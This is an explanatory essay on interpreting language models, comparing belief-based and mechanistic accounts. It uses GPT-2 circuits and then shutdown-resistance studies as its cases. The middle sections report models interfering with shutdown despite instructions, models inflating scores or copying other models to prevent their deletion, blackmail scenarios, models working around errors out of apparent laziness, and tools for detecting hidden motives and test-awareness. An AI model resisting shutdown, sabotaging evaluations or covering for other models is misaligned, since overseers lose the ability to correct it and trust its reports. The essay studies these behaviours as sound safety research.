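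- Automated methods may give errors too little weight. Giving them half the total weight raised one circuit's match on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its match on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

The gap isn't universal. One circuit for completing the documentation of a computer program matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

The best remedy was to restore parts that the handmade circuit had left out. Zhang and colleagues used one set of prompts to select 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the text. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 other prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong. The circuit's match with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random additions of a similar kind never matched more than 41.3% of the errors.

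The restored heads also helped to explain the mistakes. The circuit normally includes heads that stop the model from repeating the name of the person giving something away, but information about the object, such as the bone, can weaken this effect. When the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object with information from "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. They don't know why some objects cause these errors, so nobody could yet use this explanation to predict which objects will cause GPT-2 to make mistakes.

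These results show that a mechanistic account may not cover a network's errors. The original circuit came from research into how GPT-2 succeeds at the task, and it mostly describes those successes. Like a design-stance account, which describes how the parts are meant to work, it can fail when the network makes errors. The larger circuit shows that a mechanistic account can include the errors if researchers look for them.

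### A rule that never predicts a mistake

It is easy to overrate a circuit that matches 99.5% of correct answers. Compare it with the rule "it will answer correctly", which someone could get from the intentional stance by assuming that GPT-2 knows who received the bone and wants to say so. If the model errs on 225 of 26,000 prompts, this rule is right on the other 25,775, or 99.1%. A circuit that matches 99.5% of the correct answers and 15% of the errors is right on

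0.995 × 25,775 + 0.15 × 225 ≈ 25,680

prompts, or 98.8%. The circuit loses because there are so many correct answers that even a 0.5% failure rate on them costs more than it gains on the errors.

The same calculation with the percentages that Zhang and colleagues measured on their 26,000 prompts gives these results:

| Forecast | Overall accuracy | Errors predicted | Share of predicted errors that were real |
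|---|---|---|---|
| "It will answer correctly" | 99.1% | 0 of 225 | – |
| Handmade circuit | 98.6% | 32 of 225 | 16% |
| Circuit with restored heads | 98.7% | 169 of 225 | 38% |

Even the larger circuit is less accurate overall than the rule, but the rule doesn't help predict when the model will fail. When the larger circuit predicts an error, the model makes one 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a prompt chosen at random. Whether the mechanistic forecast is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

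It also depends on how often the model fails. With an error rate of *e*, the circuit in the first calculation beats the rule on overall accuracy if

0.15*e* > 0.005(1 − *e*)

This is true when *e* is above about 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues scored only which of the two names GPT-2 preferred. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model was 79.7% accurate in its own run of the name task. If a circuit had the same matching rates in that run, it would predict the model's choice correctly about 82% of the time, and the rule would do so about 80% of the time.

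Neither comparison is quite fair, because the rule needs no access to the model, while testing the circuit means running an altered copy of the network. Anyone who can do that can also run the original and see its answer. The rule's success also isn't strong evidence for belief attribution, because someone who had only counted GPT-2's past successes would adopt the same rule.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use predictions drawn from a model's internals to find weaknesses that existing tests miss. Researchers have done this at least once. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model's attention patterns during a counting task, predicted that a kind of visual illusion would make it fail, and used the result to support their account of the mechanism. The rule "it will answer correctly" could not have produced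 that prediction.

### Beliefs and mechanisms on the same inputs

None of these studies compared mechanistic forecasts with forecasts from attributed beliefs and desires on the same inputs, and no published study seems to have done so. The closest work on attributed beliefs, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), did not test mechanistic forecasts. It infers a model's beliefs from some of its responses and uses them to predict others, such as predicting a decision from the probabilities the model has stated. The hardest tests involved a subject and a way of framing the instructions that the researchers had not used to fit their method. More capable models were easier to predict because they were more consistent across settings.

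Other methods predict behavior without attributing beliefs or identifying mechanisms. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to predict what a language model will do on other inputs from one example of its written reasoning. It finds that the reasoning contains information about future behavior that is not apparent from an ordinary reading. If such a forecaster predicted behavior better than both a belief attribution and a circuit, the philosophical dispute would matter less to people who only want predictions.

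A competition due to report in December 2026 could show how well internal evidence works on harder problems. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants predict whether a model that has solved a difficult mathematics problem will still succeed when the organizers change the problem, for instance by using different numbers. In early trials on one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entrants may use output probabilities as well as activations, so a winning entry wouldn't necessarily be mechanistic.

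A direct comparison could start with the name-completion prompts, since researchers already have circuits for them. Someone relying on attributed beliefs would have to predict which prompts GPT-2 gets wrong before seeing its answers, instead of always predicting a correct answer. They might suppose, for example, that GPT-2 loses track of who is giving and who is receiving in longer sentences. The researchers would need to score errors and correct answers separately, because errors are so rare that overall accuracy would favor whichever forecaster predicted the fewest errors.

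## A disputed case: why models resist being shut down

When working as agents, some language models interfere with a mechanism that is about to shut them down. A natural explanation is that they want to survive. Two research teams tested this and other explanations on nearly the same task, and much of their disagreement is about which combination of belief and desire fits the results.

### Palisade's experiment

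Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of mathematics problems. A model had to run a command to request each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The model could make the request and leave its work unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

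The version that Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed greatly. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the current task, and fell to 2% only when the message put the shutdown instruction above every other instruction.

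Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were consistently less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, since we might expect a model to give a developer's instructions at least as much weight as a user's.

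Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from these rates. They come from one task in which continuing to run did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction came from one model.

### What Gemini wrote before it acted

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in a close copy of Palisade's task. The team first read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to itself after the shutdown message. In the trials where the user had told it to comply and it didn't, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. The team suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which of them mattered more, and changed them to find out. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 trials.

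| What the team told Gemini | Trials in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown moved to after the task | 100% |

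The team counted a model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem. Gemini failed if it submitted its answers early or looked at a file first, so its 7% compliance rate doesn't mean it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

The instruction that raised compliance from 84% to 100% both set the priority and told Gemini to keep requesting problems. It included the second part because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting that misunderstanding.

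The same wording also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials each. These results don't rule out rare exceptions. If a model resisted in 0.3% of trials, a run of 1,000 would still have about a one in 20 chance of showing no resistance.

### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations were in play:

- Self-preservation: the model wants to keep running, whatever it is doing.
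- Finishing the task: the model wants to complete the work in front of it, and shutdown is an obstacle.
- Unclear instructions: the model wants to do what the user asked, and believes that the user cares more about the problems than about the shutdown.

They all predict resistance in Palisade's original experiment, but they come apart when the experiment changes.

| Change | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Unclear instructions | Result |
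|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | It stops | It stops | It stopped in all three models DeepMind tested |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | It continues | It continues | It stops | It stopped in DeepMind's three models and fell to 2% in Grok 4 |
| Clear instructions, plus a threat to wipe the model | It returns | It stays as it was | It stays away | It stayed away in DeepMind's three models |

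Moving the shutdown to the end of the task distinguishes self-preservation from the other two explanations, because a model that wanted to survive would still have a reason to resist. Clarifying which instruction takes priority helps separate a desire to finish the task from a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance in this task better than a survival drive did.

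Grok 4, which DeepMind didn't test, fits this conclusion less well. It resisted two-thirds of the time even when it was told to allow the shutdown even at the expense of its current task, an instruction that leaves little doubt about what the user wants. A strong desire to finish the task would explain that, but only if a still more forceful instruction could override the desire.

The predictions in the table also assume that each desire is strong enough to win. Suppose a model resists whenever

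*F* + *S* > *p* × *O*

where *F* is its desire to finish, *S* its desire to keep running, *O* its desire to obey, and *p* how sure it is that the shutdown instruction comes first. Let *F* be 5, *S* be 1 and *O* be 10. With unclear instructions, *p* might be 0.3, and the model resists because 6 is more than 3. With clear instructions *p* is 1, and the model complies because 6 is less than 10. It also complies after the task, when *F* is zero, and under the threat of being wiped, even if that raises *S* from 1 to 4. This model has a desire to survive and would pass every one of DeepMind's tests.

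Google DeepMind accepts that models could have a mild preference for survival, and argues only that the wording affects the results too much for this task to measure one. A better test would remove the influence of the desire to obey, for example by letting a model with no work left choose whether to keep running when nobody has expressed a wish either way.

What models say about being retired may also be evidence. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. An explanation based on training might be that they have simply learned to talk about retirement differently. Models can describe themselves inaccurately, as Claude did with its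 arithmetic, so it would help to know whether the models that express the most aversion also resist shutdown most often.

### Palisade's reply

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, the explanation DeepMind had argued against. They think the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and say that Neel Nanda, who carried out the DeepMind investigation with Senthooran Rajamanoharan, agrees. This explanation also matches the title of the paper by Schlatter and colleagues, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*.

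They also pointed out that telling models that shutdown took priority over all other instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. When DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording in its own version of the task, it also found that wording less effective than DeepMind's. The results therefore broadly agree that clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance, and that how much remains depends on the model and the exact wording.

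Palisade's researchers don't consider the wording decisive. With enough searching, people can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, and perhaps one that produces it. How hard the experimenters had to search therefore matters, and Palisade's researchers say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt.

### Is a means to an end still self-preservation?

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as self-preservation. The instrumental convergence argument, made by Nick Bostrom and others, is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay running, because it can't pursue the goal after being shut down. One reader commented on Google DeepMind's post that the results fit this argument well. In the reader's view, the models recognize that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, but for now they give more weight to explicit instructions. The reader expects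 such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that people can write an instruction against every unwanted shortcut.

One of the investigators replied that a model can resist because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment provides evidence only for the first explanation. If the motive comes from the task, resistance should disappear when the task ends or the user withdraws it. A general tendency should also appear in conversations where the model has nothing to finish.

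Thorstad questions whether having a goal would lead an agent to resist shutdown. An agent can have several goals, and one of them may be respect for what people want. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but not after its owner has told it to let go. A model could similarly prefer to finish its work unless someone asks it to stop. That would explain why o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown almost every time but hardly ever did so when instructed to allow it.

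### Mistaking a test for a puzzle

Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it sometimes misunderstood the situation. In 33% of the cases where it failed to comply with the original instructions, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% among the failures that remained after the user had told Gemini to comply.

Per 1,000 trials, telling Gemini to comply reduced failures without this suspicion from about 620 to about 20, but failures with it only from about 310 to 140. So the instruction worked well when Gemini took the shutdown at face value, but much less well when it thought getting around the shutdown might be the point of the exercise.

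In a 2026 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this more closely in three other sets of tests, including one in which a model could use blackmail to prevent its deletion. The team used another language model to find trials in which Gemini clearly recognized that the situation was artificial, and to classify what Gemini thought was going on. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it thought someone was testing its ethics or trying to trap it, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a story.

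Whether noticing a test predicted better behavior in Gemini depended on what it believed the test was for, although many people assume that any model that notices a test will behave better. The team found this association but didn't show that the belief caused the behavior. It also noted that Gemini could still do harm if the explanation is right, because it might see a real situation as a puzzle too.

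### Models that protect other models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models also act to prevent the shutdown of other models. In the experiments, described in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a model had to evaluate another model's work or manage its files at a fictional company. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven models tested sometimes prevented this, for example by inflating scores or saving a copy of the other model. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task and calling it unethical.

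A desire to finish the task can't explain this behavior, because the models acted against their task. They also did so even though the prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal. According to Kahn, an earlier DeepMind study had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language.

The researchers suggested that the models might be playing a role, reproducing patterns from human writing, applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes them as also raising the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity". Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that the researchers don't know the reason.

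Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. A general aversion to causing harm should also lead a model to protect a human employee from being fired, whereas solidarity among AI systems should not. The researchers hadn't yet tested this. If the models are playing a role, the behavior should become rarer as the scenario becomes more realistic. The researchers repeated some trials in software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the other model. But the scenario was the same, so it may have seemed just as fictional.

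The existing results offer a few clues. The models were more protective of partners they had reason to trust than of uncooperative ones. Human stories about loyalty would predict this, but a general aversion to harm wouldn't by itself. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. If it simply wanted to survive, the other model's presence shouldn't have made such a difference.

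Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five newer models in seven settings and found that the models often acted as if they cared about one another's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, for example by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of this regard for models from their own family. Cassel and colleagues call the regard "apparent" because they can't easily establish that concern for the other model caused the behavior.

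### Telling a motive from a mistake

Researchers connected with the DeepMind team have since tried to make such investigations more systematic. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 forum essay, calls this work "model forensics". It counts a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. It lists ten cases of alarming behavior for which investigators found a more innocent explanation, including the shutdown experiment. In another case, deleting a sentence instructing Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

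*Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, sets out the usual method. Investigators read a model's written reasoning to get ideas about its motive, then change the situation to test them, because the reasoning isn't reliable enough to use alone. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied why Kimi K2.5, when asked to improve a funding pitch, often warned investors that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance. The model gave many reasons at once. Removing the ethically troubling details lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often. But ethics wasn't the only motive, since the model issued a warning in 88% of trials when the email was going to the company's board and in only 23% when it was going to a regulator.

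The forum essay describes a case in which the innocent explanation failed. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a file to a software project, but existing errors blocked the change, and in 13% of trials it worked around them instead of fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never advised another agent to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The investigators concluded that the model was lazy. They found no sign that it tried to hide its shortcuts, but weren't sure their test would have detected this.

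These explanations attribute desires and beliefs to the model instead of describing a circuit. "It wanted to finish" attributes a desire, and "it thought the user cared more about the problems" attributes a belief. Researchers chose between them by changing what the model had reason to believe. DeepMind's interpretability team works for the company that makes Gemini, but it still relied on prompts and written reasoning for its shutdown study. The forum essay openly adopts a view like the intentional stance, defining motives as simple factors that help to explain a model's behavior in many contexts.

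It also includes an objection, credited mostly to Lindsey, that this may not always work. One circuit in a model might drive an action while another represents the same action as wrong. It would then be unclear whether the model "knew" that it was violating the user's intent, and changing the prompt might not reveal the conflict. Researchers would have to look for it in the model's activations.

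## Tools that put internal activity into words

Some recent tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences, often in terms of what the model suspects, plans or wants. They come close to providing a readable record for an investigator who suspects that one part of a model drives an action while another represents it as wrong. They also bear on the forecast that mechanistic accounts will replace mental vocabulary, because the researchers who study models' internals are using more of that vocabulary in this work.

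### A running record of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. The central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to keep a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers. His sample log for a single chess move lists the goal of winning, the judgment (with 80% confidence) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

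No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that Dallas is in Texas arguably also believes that Dallas is in Texas or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore record only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanisms responsible. Such a log for Inspector Clouseau would show whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or the one about the train.

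Chalmers wants the project to go ahead without first settling whether AI systems have minds. He suggests using "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of getting it to 70.

### From concepts to statements to attitudes

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's server, and a tool detects that the concepts "server", "crash" and "tonight" are active in the agent. Detecting concepts is the easiest step in thought logging. One method is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. Labels can mislead even at this step, and Chalmers points out that a feature labeled "sycophancy" may be active when a model flatters someone, whether or not the model has any concept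 of flattery.

The next step is to find how the concepts combine into a statement. The same three concepts could be active whether the agent is representing that the server will crash tonight or that it won't. Someone who finds "Greg", "Ana", "Italy" and "France" active doesn't know who lives where. Chalmers discusses research by Feng and colleagues that partly solves this problem in small artificial settings. They trained probes to find names and countries, and another probe to detect which name goes with which country. They could then recover whole statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy".

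The last step is to identify the agent's attitude toward the statement. Suppose the statement is that the server will crash tonight. If the agent believes this, we should expect it to warn the people who use the server. If it only fears a crash, it may check the backups while still expecting a quiet night. If it wants a crash, it may leave a fault unrepaired. It may also be imagining a crash to write an emergency plan. If a log recorded only the statement, we wouldn't know which of these to expect.

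Philosophers mostly explain what an inner state represents by what causes it, which Chalmers calls information, or by what it causes, which he calls use. Information may be enough to identify the concept of a crash, but telling a belief about a crash from a desire for one depends much more on use, because the desire leads to actions that would cause a crash. Truth probes are designed to detect belief-like states, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. A model's written reasoning often includes goals, but it can be inaccurate about how the model reached its answer.

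### Asking questions about activations

Newer tools try to produce whole sentences directly. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the model they wanted to study. They gave the copy a question along with some placeholder tokens, and added the original model's activations at the placeholders. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

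- questions about the instructions the original model had received, such as what tone to use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true
- requests to predict the words before or after those that produced the activations

The oracles were then tested on models that had learned something new in further training. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Others followed coded instructions that they wouldn't reveal, or had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracles' own training had included no activations from these models.

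| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coded instructions | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations |
| The secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method |
| Facts about an invented person, given only the name | About 14% | About 5% for a model without oracle training |

The last row is for open models. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but it did not clearly change with the amount of oracle training.

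Karvonen and colleagues' oracles often give wrong answers, partly because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its own activations. It also describes a remedy from other researchers, who ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree. This should remove random guesses, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time. In experiments with secret words, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that training an oracle on the particular model under investigation can leave the oracle unable to detect certain concepts.

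### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An oracle can also be right without using any information from the activations that wasn't already in the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. A trained describer given Llama 3's activations was right 64% of the time on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama 3 given only the text. With another model, Ministral, the text-only copy did better, at 68% compared with 61%.

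Li and colleagues also reconstructed the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the describer on most kinds of question. A describer might therefore recover "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues gave the describer and the model under study different knowledge, and found that the describer often answered from its own.

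Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of this experiment with invented people. Their oracles had never learned the facts about those people, so they couldn't have answered from memory. Their 14% accuracy is therefore better evidence that an oracle can read another model's knowledge than a much higher score on well-known facts would be, but it also shows that the oracles rarely succeeded.

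### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they already know the answers to, and nobody has a list of correct descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation:

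1. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

They measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the descriptions capture:

share = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

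If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the share of error removed is 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by rewording the descriptions or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

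The researchers also tested whether changing a description could change the model's output. They repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found "rabbit" in the description of the activations at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations. When they added the difference between these two sets of activations to the model's own, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time.

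The descriptions have also helped to explain unexpected behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activity well before the answer began suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. These descriptions in mental terms led the researchers to a design-stance hypothesis, that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They later found such data.

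### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. In one case, the model had read a text about Korean historical records. According to the description, the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of records, but it did not. Descriptions were more reliable about a text's general theme than about names and quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

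Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. These findings all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text, but a claim that the model feels suspicious can't be checked that way.

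For that reason, the researchers treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. In one test, they rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a circuit graph supported this. Deception also came up in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They relied on when the word appeared because the word alone couldn't distinguish noticing from planning.

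### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had shifted toward work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at different levels of abstraction. Translating a model's internal activity into text, by contrast with full explanation, is proving tractable.

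One reason for the change is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also has to investigate more cases of unwanted behavior, and Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

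Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about mechanisms. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence of hopelessly tangled networks was misread. Even if this is right, researchers would still need to work out how millions of understandable neurons together produce a particular decision.

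In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) doubts that any verbal description of a model's internal activity can be fully trusted, because models compute with numbers and translating those numbers into words loses information. He concludes that some safeguards have to work without interpreting that activity.

### Do the mental words describe anything?

These developments can be read as evidence that mental vocabulary is useful in interpretability. Researchers with full access to a model's activations still ask what it suspects or intends, and the answers have helped them find faults. Chalmers would expect this, because although he accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict better, he thinks it may be too complicated for people to follow and may miss patterns that attitudes capture. An eliminativist could reply that a convenient display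 isn't a theory, just as the "folders" on a computer screen help people find files although the disk contains nothing like a folder.

The other interpretation is that a describer would use mental words whatever was inside the model, because it learned to write from human text. This is a serious possibility for the verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. They began its training with summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model reading a text must be "thinking about", using a prompt that they say "deliberately leads the witness". The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings survived the rest of the training, so a habit of using mental words could have survived too.

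These tools' strongest evidence about beliefs concerns whether a model realizes it is being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions indicated that it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned it in writing. Making the prompts more realistic generally reduced the rate or left it unchanged. But the descriptions also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions as tests. In both, the user was discussing how to design tests, and the concept of a test was active without the model believing it was being tested.

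Another experiment used the task in which a user asks for an odd number but the prompt rewards even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting change in activations made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the original behavior was sensitive to small details of the setup. But the edit changed the stated consequence of choosing even numbers, not the model's attitude to that consequence, so it would have worked equally well if the description had contained no mental words.

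In an auditing exercise, descriptions also helped identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. That verbalizer began as a copy of the same retrained model, so it could already have contained information about the motive. The exercise shows that the tool is useful to an auditor, but it lacks the separation of knowledge that Li and colleagues recommend.

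### A test that would separate the two interpretations

Researchers could test mental words such as "expects" and "wants" by changing a model's attitude toward a statement while keeping the statement the same. They might train one copy of a model to expect the server to crash, another to want it to crash, and a third to write stories in which it crashes. They would first use the copies' behavior to confirm that the attitudes differ. For example, the copy that expects a crash should warn people, and the copy that wants one should pass up chances to prevent it.

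All three copies would read the same prompt about the server, and a describer given no information about their training would describe their activations. Judges who saw only the descriptions would try to match each one to its copy. If the describer's choice of mental words did not depend on the activations, the judges would be right about a third of the time. If the judges did much better, the researchers could change "expects" to "wants" in a description of the first copy, convert the edit into a change in activations, and see whether that copy began to behave like the second.

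Success would show that the words correspond to a real difference, but not that researchers need those words. To test that, they could train another describer on summaries without any mental vocabulary and compare how well the two sets of descriptions predicted the copies' behavior in new situations. If the plain descriptions did equally well without distinguishing expecting from wanting, the mental words would be unnecessary. But the new descriptions might instead include phrases like "a state that leads to actions that make a crash more likely". That phrase would be another name for a desire, and the change of vocabulary would be what Ramsey and colleagues call ontologically conservative.
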